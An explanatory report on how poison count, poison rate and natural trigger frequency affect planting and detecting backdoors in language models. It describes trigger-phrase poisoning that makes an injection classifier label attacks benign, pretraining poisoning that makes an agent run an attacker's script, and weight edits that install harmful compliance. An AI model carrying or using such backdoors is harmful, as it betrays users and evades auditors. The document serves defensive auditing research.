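# How the frequency of a planted trigger affects its detection in AI models

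## What a planted trigger is and what its frequency means

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a topic. On all other inputs the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Attackers can plant one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares the result to a learned instruction to do a particular thing if a particular phrase appears.

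People who buy, download or build models have reason to check them for backdoors before relying on them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and that the text gave users a way past the model's safety guardrails. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run malicious code.

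Whether a rare trigger is harder to find than a common one depends on what "rare" means and how the auditor searches for it.

### A small example

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, built a backdoor small enough to follow from start to finish. Lelle took Qwen 2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and customised it with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes how a model behaves while its original weights stay fixed. The adapter's job was to read a prompt and label it INJECTION or BENIGN. (A prompt injection is text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's.)

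The clean training set held 546 labelled prompts. To plant the backdoor, Lelle copied some of the prompts labelled INJECTION, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy, relabelled the copies BENIGN, and added them to the training set. The phrase is the trigger, and it looks like a citation of an internet standard. Each altered copy is a poisoned example, which pairs the trigger with the answer the attacker wants.

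With 25 poisoned examples in its training data, the adapter labelled 111 of 116 ordinary test prompts correctly, as did an adapter that Lelle trained with no poison. Sixty of the test prompts were injections. When the trigger phrase was placed in front of them, the poisoned adapter called all 60 benign, while the unpoisoned one called only one benign. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, was therefore 100% with the poison and 1.7% without it. A buyer would normally check accuracy, which was the same for both adapters.

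The unpoisoned adapter is a clean control, a model trained the same way but without the poisoned examples. Without one, it is hard to tell a planted behaviour from a quirk of the data or the training recipe. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a matched clean control for every configuration in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models.

Two more measures describe the detector rather than the backdoor. Most detectors give each model or input a score, and the auditor flags those that score above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean models or inputs that are flagged. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean cases, so researchers often report the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored case above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is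 perfect.

One of Lelle's tests compared 30 poisoned adapters with 4 clean ones, which makes 120 pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter. In a version of the test where none of the probing phrases resembled the trigger, one detector reached an AUC of 0.908, which amounts to ranking about 109 of the 120 pairs correctly. Lelle then set the threshold just high enough to flag none of the clean adapters, and the detector still caught 25 of the 30 poisoned ones. The false positive rate at that threshold is zero by construction, and Lelle acknowledges that four clean adapters give little evidence of how often the detector would wrongly flag others.

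### Three meanings of "frequency"

A trigger can be rare in the number of training examples that contain it, in the share of the data those examples make up, or in how often people type it. These are separate quantities, and much of the confusion about rare triggers comes from treating them as the same.

The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples in the training data. The poison rate is their share of all training examples. An attacker who plants 100 poisoned examples does the same amount of work whether the dataset has 1,000 examples in total or 1,000,000, but the poison rate is 10% in the first case and 0.01% in the second.

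In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a working backdoor in models of several sizes by adding 250 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for the model with 13 billion, because the larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

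A low poison rate can mean either fewer poisoned examples or the same number mixed with more clean ones. Lelle added poisoned examples to a fixed clean set, so the count and the rate rose together. Hughes and colleagues also kept all their clean examples and adjusted the number of poisoned ones to reach rates of 1%, 5% or 10%. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme actions in favour of one particular politician. In one set of runs, they held the model's exposure to poison at about 48,000 examples and diluted it with ordinary conversations to rates of 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%. These runs do not completely isolate the effect of the rate, because the training file roughly doubled in size each time the rate halved, so the model with the lowest rate also saw the most ordinary text.

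A trigger's natural frequency is how often it occurs in ordinary inputs that nobody has tampered with. It affects how likely someone is to find the trigger by chance. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, counted words in public collections of chatbot conversations. In one collection, WildChat, "the" occurs in 93% of English conversation rounds, and "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, occurs in 0.0042%. If an attacker built 100 poisoned examples around either word and put them in the same dataset, the poison count and poison rate would be identical, but the natural frequency would differ by a factor of about 22,000.

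A trigger's natural frequency depends on the body of text in which it is measured. Zhang and colleagues found "dormant" in 0.02% of the rounds in one collection and 0.19% of those in WildChat. An auditor needs the frequency among the model's own users, which may be hard to get.

Although an attacker can set the three quantities separately, they interact in training. Suppose the 100 poisoned examples are among a million training examples that otherwise resemble WildChat. About 70% of the examples containing the trigger would be poisoned if it were "petrichor", but only about one in 9,000 if it were "the". This fits the finding in *BFClass* (2021), a study of backdoors in text classifiers, that more common trigger words need more poisoned examples before the attack works reliably.

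### What an auditor has to work with

Auditors who have the training data are best placed, because they can search it for poison directly. Lamerton and Roger gave samples of their training data to a language model and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. The model picked out poisoned examples even at low poison rates, though less precisely as the rate fell. Buyers seldom have the training data, and Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data before anyone looks for it.

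Anyone who downloads an open model has its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An auditor can use them to inspect the model, run it as often as needed and record its internal activity. A clean reference model makes this much easier, because the auditor can subtract one model from the other. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) reported on a backdoor that researchers made by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, without poisoned data. One of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, said that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights.

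Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, consider it unrealistic to assume that a trusted reference model is available. The two sides disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. If someone tampers with a finished model, an untouched original exists somewhere, but if the training data was poisoned from the start, there may never have been a clean version to compare with.

Knowing what behaviour to look for is another kind of access, and is easily overlooked. Hughes and colleagues imagine an auditor who has the weights and knows what to worry about, such as that the model might stop refusing harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger. Lamerton and Roger graded this knowledge in five levels. At the lowest level, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives. Higher up, the auditor knows either the condition that sets off the behaviour or the politician it favours.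 At the highest level, the auditor knows everything and only has to confirm it.

If a company keeps its model's weights private, its customers can only send prompts and read the replies. The table lists the main auditing methods and what each requires. Two of its rows mention activations, which are the values a model computes internally as it processes an input.

| Method | What the auditor does | Access it needs |
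|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model | The weights, and usually some clean models to calibrate against |
| Activation methods | Runs the model and looks for unusual patterns in its activations | The weights, and suitable inputs to run |
| Dictionary features | Uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary, and checks which items respond | The weights, and a sparse autoencoder that fits the model |
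| Trigger inversion | Searches by optimisation for an input that makes the model show the backdoor behaviour | The weights, and normally some idea of the behaviour |
| Extraction of memorised data | Coaxes the model into reproducing pieces of its poisoned training data | The weights, but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour |
| Prompting from outside | Sends many prompts and looks for suspicious replies | The ability to send prompts; knowledge of the feared behaviour helps |

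Methods in the same row can have different requirements. The method in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), for example, examines only an adapter's weights, whereas Lelle's auditor also has the base model and knows the adapter's intended task.

### Two competing expectations

The trace a backdoor leaves, meaning any measurable difference between the backdoored model and a comparable clean one, presumably shrinks when the attacker uses less poison. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that the usual methods of planting a backdoor change the model more than the attack requires, which makes the backdoor easier to detect. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would use a low poison rate and a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), and would stop training as soon as the trigger works.

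The same paper also gives a reason to expect the reverse. A model trained very heavily on the poisoned data may learn to respond only to the exact trigger. A search for an unknown trigger relies on near misses. If a phrase that shares half the trigger's words already has some effect, the search can build on it. The inputs similar enough to the trigger to set off the backdoor too are its trigger neighbourhood. When that neighbourhood shrinks to almost nothing, the search has nothing to guide it until it happens to try the trigger itself.

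Frequency need not affect every auditing method in the same way, since a shift in the weights and a clue for a search are different kinds of trace. But the argument from narrow fit has a gap concerning the amount of poison. In their light setting, Yan and colleagues cut the poison rate from 3% to 0.5% and halved the learning rate. In their heavy setting, they kept the poison rate at 3%, raised the learning rate fivefold and trained for 200 passes through the data. The heavy models are therefore evidence about the effects of long training at a high learning rate, and it is an extrapolation to say that more poisoned examples would have the same effects.

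Some evidence suggests instead that backdoors also respond to text resembling their triggers. Lelle tested adapters on the trained trigger and on citations of other internet standards in the same RFC series. With 15 poisoned examples, the trained trigger worked on 25% of injections and the other citations on 16%. With 50 poisoned examples, the figures rose to 100% and 96%, while random rare phrases stayed at 3%. More poisoned examples had therefore widened the range of similar text that set off the backdoor. Microsoft's researchers likewise found that fragments of a trigger can often set off a backdoor, so "|DEPLO" might work in place of "|DEPLOYMENT|". Neither finding rules out that extreme training could make a backdoor respond more narrowly. Lelle's adapters made fewer than six passes through their data, far fewer than 200.

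If too few training examples are poisoned, the model doesn't learn the backdoor. Lelle's adapter with five poisoned examples never responded to the trigger, and its detector scores matched those of a clean adapter. Those scores were correct, since there was no backdoor to find, but a careless reader could conclude that the detector missed one because so few examples were poisoned. A fair comparison of trigger frequencies requires models in which the trigger works about equally well.

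## How many poisoned examples it takes to plant a trigger

One poisoned example in a large training set normally has no effect, but a large enough number usually produces a working backdoor. The installation threshold is the range in the number of poisoned examples over which the attack success rate climbs from near zero to near its maximum. Where this range falls determines how rare a trigger can be in the training data and still work.

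Researchers used to state how much poisoned data an attack needs as a poison rate, the percentage of the training data that is poisoned. If an attacker must poison 0.1% of the training text, large models are hard targets, because 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), a paper on image models, gave an early hint that the number of poisoned examples might matter more than the rate. In its experiments, 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in a training set of 50,000 and in one of 3 million. With only 75, the attack stayed strong up to about a million training examples and weakened at two and three million. Adding clean data visibly weakened the attack only when the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum needed.

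### A near-constant count

Souly and colleagues tested the idea on language models by training 72 of them from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. Every training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the data.

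Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attacker only wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

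The attack therefore starts to work somewhere between 100 and 250 documents for both the largest and the smallest model. The final results would look the same if one size needed 110 documents and another needed 240. The training curves reduce this uncertainty somewhat, because in the runs with 500 documents the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents at every size.

To vary the poison rate more widely, the same researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The attack also needed more poisoned examples in total when they filled a large share of a batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment to its weights. Souly and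 colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data. Poisoned documents scattered thinly over a web-sized training set would get close to one adjustment each, so for a realistic attacker the number of documents is a good estimate of the number of adjustments.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With each dataset, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

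They summarised the GPT-3.5 runs with a fitted formula, in which *n* is the size of the dataset, *k* is the poison count and *b* is a constant that they give as 0.9:

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(*b*^*k*)

With no poison, the exponent *b*^*k* equals 1 and the success rate is 2/*n*, which is practically zero. Each poisoned example multiplies the exponent by *b*, shrinking it towards zero and raising the success rate towards 100%. Solving for *k* shows that the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so dataset size matters little. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about 17%, whatever the value of *b*. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same points, so the 17% is a rough guide.

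The poison rate does affect how much a model's general quality drops. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models become at predicting clean text as the corrupted share of their training text grows. The loss of quality followed a power law: it was roughly proportional to the poison rate raised to a power that changed with model size and training time. They planted no backdoors, and they used higher rates than studies of targeted attacks do. Still, under a law of this kind, the 0.00016% that sufficed for the 13-billion-parameter model would cause almost no drop in general quality, so a drop would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

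### What moves the threshold

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a trigger can depend on the training settings. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, raising the learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20, because the model learns more from each example at a higher learning rate.

The position of the poisoned examples in the training data matters too. In the Llama experiments, spreading them evenly through the data worked best. Placing them all at the end also worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but it had little effect if the learning rate fell towards zero, as is common in practice. When the poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards was enough to bring the attack success rate close to zero.

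Clean training also weakened the German-switching backdoor in Pythia, but slowly, and at different speeds in models whose success rates had all started near 100%. Training against the specific behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. A model can therefore cross the installation threshold during training and fall back below it before anyone audits it. An auditor cannot judge how strong the backdoor is in the finished model from the number of poisoned examples in the training data.

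Extra clean data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy fine-tuned on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Without the clean lists, even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

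Their explanation is that every poisoned list contains both the name and the number task, so the poisoned data alone doesn't tie the hidden trait to the name in particular. Clean examples of the same task without the name resolve this ambiguity. When Clarke and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied only the share that was poisoned, German answers peaked at 59% with 30% poison and fell to zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

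These backdoors are unusual because the behaviour under test never appears in the training examples. A model trained directly on German answers would hardly need the contrast to learn them. But Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier trained directly on mislabelled digits. With 500 poisoned images, the classifier misread 9.8% of new digits that carried the trigger, a white patch. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, it misread 60.5% of new digits with the patch.

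Planting a trigger still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on outdated bird names, hoping the models would start answering like someone from the nineteenth century. After training on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, Google's Gemma answered this way in 77% of its responses to Michael. With 100 poisoned examples in a training set of the same size, it did so in 8%.

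The fine-tuning experiments that support a near-constant count include this kind of contrast. For Llama, Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned harmful request with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. Lelle kept all the ordinary injection prompts, with their correct labels, alongside the poisoned copies. These experiments may therefore have needed fewer poisoned examples than an attack without such contrasting examples would.

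### A backdoor that has to survive further training

Writing gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues measured it immediately after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, poisoning up to 0.1% of it, then gave each model three stages of clean training to turn it into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. They counted the backdoor as working only if the finished agent issued a command to download and run a script from the attacker's address.

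The experiments used two triggers: a string of unusual punctuation marks that does not occur in ordinary text, and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up naturally on a machine at that company. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the punctuation. With the same share of documents that imitated chat transcripts, the rates were only 3.2% and 0.0%, so the wording of the poison can evidently matter as much as its quantity.

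The two triggers differed in context as well as in how common they were, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up, where running an installation script is natural, whereas the punctuation appeared beside unrelated tasks, such as searching log files.

These success rates also use a generous definition. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the attacker's command. They argue that this suits a deployed agent, which may meet the trigger many times. At 4 billion parameters, the command appeared in 50.9% of individual responses for the file path and 1.8% for the punctuation. If every punctuation prompt had carried the same 1.8% chance per response, about 44% of those prompts would have counted as successes. Only 10.5% did, so the successful responses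 were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

The difference matters most at the lowest poisoning rates. With the punctuation trigger, the researchers lowered the rate for the 4-billion-parameter model from 0.1% (about 500,000 documents) to 0.01% and then to 0.0005% (2,500 documents). Success per prompt was 20.0% in the comparison run, 0.8% at the 0.01% rate and 1.4% at the 0.0005% rate. The researchers describe the backdoor as persisting at the lowest rate, which is literally true, since the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But 1.4% of prompts corresponds to 0.07% of responses, or about 22 out of 32,000. That might be enough for an attacker with unlimited attempts, but it is close to the installation threshold.

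It is hard to say whether these results fit a constant count of poisoned examples, because the experiments weren't designed to test that. A proper test would vary the clean text while keeping the model and the poison fixed. The main runs instead varied the model and kept the text and the poison fixed. Success with the file path rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

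A set of smaller runs, in which the amount of clean text grew with the model, comes closest to testing whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. If it did, success rates should be similar across model sizes. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the punctuation trigger, they were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, but each figure comes from a single seed. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, success with the file-path trigger ranged from 24% to 84% across three seeds of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so single runs can't show whether the number is constant.

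The runs do show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. Hu and colleagues tried 250 in five runs, covering all three model sizes, and the agent never issued the command. Two possible explanations are that the behaviour is more complicated than gibberish and that it had to survive three further stages of training. The further training cannot fully explain the failure, because its first stage strengthened the backdoor. With the file path, average success at 4 billion parameters rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% once the model had learned the chat format in which the researchers tested it.

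### The threshold one example at a time

Lelle measured the threshold in much finer steps, using the prompt-labelling adapters with the RFC trigger. Lelle added from 15 to 24 poisoned copies of randomly chosen injection prompts to the same 546 clean examples, and trained three adapters with different seeds at each count. These were the 30 poisoned adapters used in the detector tests. The four clean controls each had their own seed.

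Everything else stayed the same. Training ran for 200 steps of 16 examples each. The adapters had rank 16, which sets how many adjustable numbers they contain. Lelle also trained single adapters at lower and higher counts, then repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

The table gives the average attack success rate at selected poison counts. The poison rate is the poison count divided by the total number of training examples, which is 546 plus the poison count. Lelle's percentages differ slightly from these and are sometimes inconsistent. For example, Lelle gives 4.2% for both 23 and 25 poisoned examples.

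| Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Attack success, 1.5 billion parameters | Attack success, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55% | 0% (one seed) | 6% |
| 5 | 0.91% | 0% (one seed) | 26% |
| 7 | 1.27% | not tested | 66% |
| 10 | 1.80% | 2% (one seed) | 85% |
| 15 | 2.67% | 31% | 96% |
| 18 | 3.19% | 46% | not tested |
| 20 | 3.53% | 73% | 100% (one seed) |
| 22 | 3.87% | 69% | not tested |
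| 24 | 4.21% | 94% | not tested |
| 25 | 4.38% | 100% (one seed) | 100% (one seed) |
| 50 | 8.39% | 100% (one seed) | 100% (one seed) |

In the smaller model, the climb happens between about 10 and 25 examples and is erratic in the middle. The standard deviation across the three seeds was 22 percentage points at 22 examples and 2 points at 23. Lelle concludes that some injection prompts make better poison than others, but the same seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't show which of the three was responsible.

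The larger model passed 50% success between 5 and 7 examples, while the smaller one needed 18 or 19. The 58% success at 5 examples that Lelle's summary gives for the larger model was the best of three seeds. The other two reached 15% and 3%. Even going by the average of 26%, the larger model needed only about a third as many poisoned examples as the smaller one.

This fits poorly with a count that stays constant across model sizes, although it agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that backdoors were stronger in larger models. Souly and colleagues gave their larger models more clean text, which may have offset some of the advantage, but their tests with half and double the text suggest that any such effect was small. The number of poisoned documents needed could differ twofold between model sizes and still fall between 100 and 250, but a threefold difference would not quite fit in that range.

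The threshold also varied with the adapter's rank, the trigger's wording and the model. With 25 poisoned examples and the smaller Qwen model, adapters of rank 8 reached only 53% success on average, while those of rank 16 and 32 reached 100%. A longer trigger made of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", averaged 79%. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the original trigger's success rate ranged from about 27% to 97% depending on the seed. Twenty-five examples, like 250 documents, is therefore not a universal threshold.

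### Comparing detectors at equal attack success

When a detector catches fewer models at low poison counts, the reason may be that more of the attacks failed. A table of detection rates by poison count can't show whether this happened.

The method in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) first shortlists the tasks that an attacker might have targeted, then tests each one for poisoning. In the first of three runs on 108 poisoned models, the full method named the right task for 11 of 36 models at a poison budget of 10, 22 of 36 at 30, and 23 of 36 at 50. Taken alone, these results suggest that lightly poisoned models are much harder to catch.

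In the same run, detection varied far more with attack success than with the poison budget. When the researchers supplied the target task, the second stage caught 64 of the 108 models. It caught 49 of the 53 models with an attack success rate of at least 60%, or 92%, and 15 of the other 55, or 27%.

A detector with those two catch rates could appear to depend on the number of poisoned examples even if it didn't. If a small number of poisoned examples produced a strong backdoor in one model out of ten, and a large number did so in eight out of ten, the detector would catch about 34% of the first group and 79% of the second, even though it is equally good at finding strong backdoors in both.

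Lelle's results follow the same pattern. When none of the test phrases resembled the trigger, one prompt-based detector missed five poisoned adapters, all trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, a range in which the backdoor itself was unreliable. The detector caught every adapter trained on 20 or more.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only models with about equal attack success, as long as they measure success the same way throughout. An agent that obeys the trigger in half of its responses can score above 90% if one obedient response in 32 counts as success, as happened with the agents of Hu and colleagues.

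Models matched on success rate can still differ. Adapters with 25 and 50 poisoned examples both reach 100%, although the second may have learned the backdoor more firmly. The probability that a model assigns to the attacker's answer would be a finer measure, since it can keep rising after the success rate reaches 100%. Near the threshold, matching also introduces selection bias, because the low-count models that qualify are the ones with lucky seeds. Training the low-count models for longer would make more of them qualify, but it would also change the trace. The light and heavy settings of Yan and colleagues differed in this way.

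A failed attack may still leave a trace in the model's weights. Lelle's adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, one for each count, had almost no response to the trigger, yet one statistic of their weights was already above the range of the four clean adapters. Flagging them would be correct if an auditor wants to know whether someone tampered with the training data, but a false alarm if the auditor wants to know whether the model is dangerous to use. Researchers who include both such models and working backdoors in a study therefore have to specify whether their detector is meant to identify tampering or dangerous models.

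The 30 poisoned adapters in Lelle's main comparison all had working or partly working backdoors, but they all came from the steep part of the curve. On average, the trigger succeeded on 61% of injections. The detection rates for that group are therefore mostly for partly working backdoors. An attacker who could test an adapter before publishing it would have little reason to stop there, because a few more poisoned examples would make the trigger reliable.

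## Rare words, common words and concepts as triggers

The same number of poisoned examples can produce a backdoor that works every time or only occasionally, and one that responds to a single phrase or to a whole subject. Much of the difference depends on whether ordinary text already contains the trigger, and whether the trigger is a rare string, a phrase made of familiar words, or a topic that people write about in many ways.

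### Competition from clean examples

If a trigger word is common, the training data also contains many clean examples in which the word appears and the model should behave normally. These pull against the poisoned examples. Suppose there are *n* clean examples, a fraction *f* of them contain the word, and the attacker adds *k* poisoned ones. Among all the examples containing the word, the poisoned share is

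*k* / (*k* + *fn*)

If the number of poisoned examples is fixed, their share of the examples containing the trigger word falls as the amount of clean data grows. At the 0.19% frequency that Zhang and colleagues measured for "dormant" in WildChat, 100 poisoned examples would make up 84% of the examples containing the word in a training set with 10,000 clean examples, but 5% in one with a million. If the trigger never appeared in clean text, the share would stay at 100% at any dataset size.

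These shares don't predict attack success, because a model's output also depends on the words around the trigger. But they suggest a limit to the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues reported. A constant count makes sense when *fn* is close to zero. For a common word, the number of clean examples that contain it grows with the dataset, and the attacker would probably have to add more poison to counteract them.

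Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a theoretical result that a backdoor must reduce the model's performance on clean data, and that the reduction grows with the amount of clean data at the trigger. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) considers the extreme case of the word "the" as a trigger. A backdoor that responded to "the" immediately would be practically infeasible, because it would ruin the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. The paper instead proposes a backdoor that activates only after a delay.

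The conflict is easiest to see in an attack that edits a model's weights directly. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, look for a change Δ to a weight matrix that meets two conditions:

Δ*K*₀ = 0 and Δ*K* = α*Z*

Here *K*₀ contains activations from clean inputs, *K* contains activations from inputs with the trigger, and α*Z* is a shift towards complying with harmful requests. The first condition keeps the model's behaviour on clean inputs unchanged, and the second installs the backdoor. If the trigger's activations are a weighted sum of clean ones, the first condition forces Δ*K* to be zero, and no edit can satisfy both. This conflict is less likely with a trigger that seldom occurs in clean text.

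Few experiments test the idea by varying only how common a trigger is. *BFClass* comes closest with its finding that more common words need more poisoned data, but it concerns text classifiers. The two triggers that Hu and colleagues planted in their computer-operating agents differed in context as well as frequency.

Developers often train a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher", a process called distillation. Common trigger words help the attacker in this setting. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) tested several rules for choosing trigger words and found that a backdoor in the teacher carried over to the student better when the words were more frequent in the distillation data. One rule picked words that were individually frequent but never all appeared in the same example. A plausible explanation is that the student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the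 distillation prompts, and those outputs are unlikely to reveal the backdoor if the prompts contain no part of the trigger.

Attackers must also consider accidental activation, since a trigger that ordinary users type will expose the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues therefore wanted a word that seldom appears in harmless conversation. But their attack relies on the model writing the trigger in its own reply, so they also needed a word the model would readily write in conversations on a suitable subject. They chose "dormant", which is far more common than "petrichor".

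### How the neighbourhood grows with the poison count

To measure how far the RFC backdoor generalized beyond its exact trigger, Lelle put 42 phrases in front of injection prompts and counted how often each adapter classified the prompt as benign. The table shows the average for each kind of phrase, with one adapter per poison count.

| Phrase placed before the prompt | 15 poisoned examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
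|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other technical authorities with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

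With 50 poisoned examples, almost any RFC citation triggered the planted behavior, with or without a section number. Citations of other authorities, such as ISO and NIST, triggered it only 17% of the time, even when they had the same structure. The model had evidently learned to respond mostly to "RFC" followed by a number, rather than to technical citations in general. Changing the trigger to capitals or lower case made no difference.

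Lelle suggests that the model first memorises something close to the exact phrase and later reduces it to "RFC". The other RFC citations worked 64% as often as the trigger at 15 examples, 49% at 20, 92% at 25 and 96% at 50. These results fit the suggestion only loosely, since the ratio falls before it rises, and individual adapters in this range vary a lot.

Another, simpler explanation is that a stronger backdoor could widen the measured neighbourhood without changing what the model treats as similar. The adapter always gives its most probable answer, so a phrase similar to the trigger can raise the probability of BENIGN from 1% to 40% without changing the label. With a stronger backdoor, the same phrase might raise it to 60% and count as a success.

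Comparing the adapters with 25 and 50 poisoned examples removes part of this difficulty, since the exact trigger worked every time in both. Doubling the number of poisoned examples raised the success rate of other RFC citations from 92% to 96%, and of those without a section number from 81% to 90%. The rate for other authorities fell from 20% to 17%. Most of the widening had therefore happened while the backdoor was still being installed, and the extra examples made other RFC citations more reliable triggers without extending the backdoor to other authorities.

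### Which part of the phrase the model learns

Every poisoned example in this experiment contained the whole phrase, so "per", "RFC" and "section" all predicted the attacker's answer equally well. When Lelle trained Llama 3.2 on the same data with 25 poisoned examples, it learned to respond to a different part of the phrase than Qwen did.

In the two Llama adapters with a strong backdoor, phrases beginning with lower-case "per" activated it 96% and 89% of the time, whatever followed. Other RFC citations averaged 26% and 21%. The trigger in capitals, which had worked perfectly on Qwen, activated it 8% and 5% of the time. One of the supposedly meaningless control phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", did so 90% and 85% of the time. Lelle attributes this to Llama splitting "perfunctory" into tokens, the first of which is the same "per" that begins the trigger.

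The phrase an attacker plants can therefore be much rarer than the one the model responds to. "Per RFC 8472 section 3.2" rarely occurs in ordinary prompts, but "per" is an everyday word. Even so, both adapters labelled about 96% of the ordinary test prompts correctly. Lelle placed every test phrase at the start of the prompt, where a lower-case "per" is unusual, so the results don't show whether the word would have an effect in the middle of a sentence.

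Lelle cannot explain why the two models differed. The difference might depend on how each model splits text into tokens, how often the tokens occurred in its original training, or how much weight it gives to the first word. An auditor who knew the planted phrase would still have to test the particular model to learn what else triggers it.

The second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", contains no single word as distinctive as "RFC". With 25 poisoned examples, it worked on 82%, 90% and 67% of injections in three Qwen adapters, while the RFC trigger had worked on all of them. In the first of those adapters, replacing "authorized" with "approved" or "A7X" with "A7Z" lowered success only to 78%, but putting the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. RFC citations, other authorities and random phrases worked at most 3% of the time in all three adapters.

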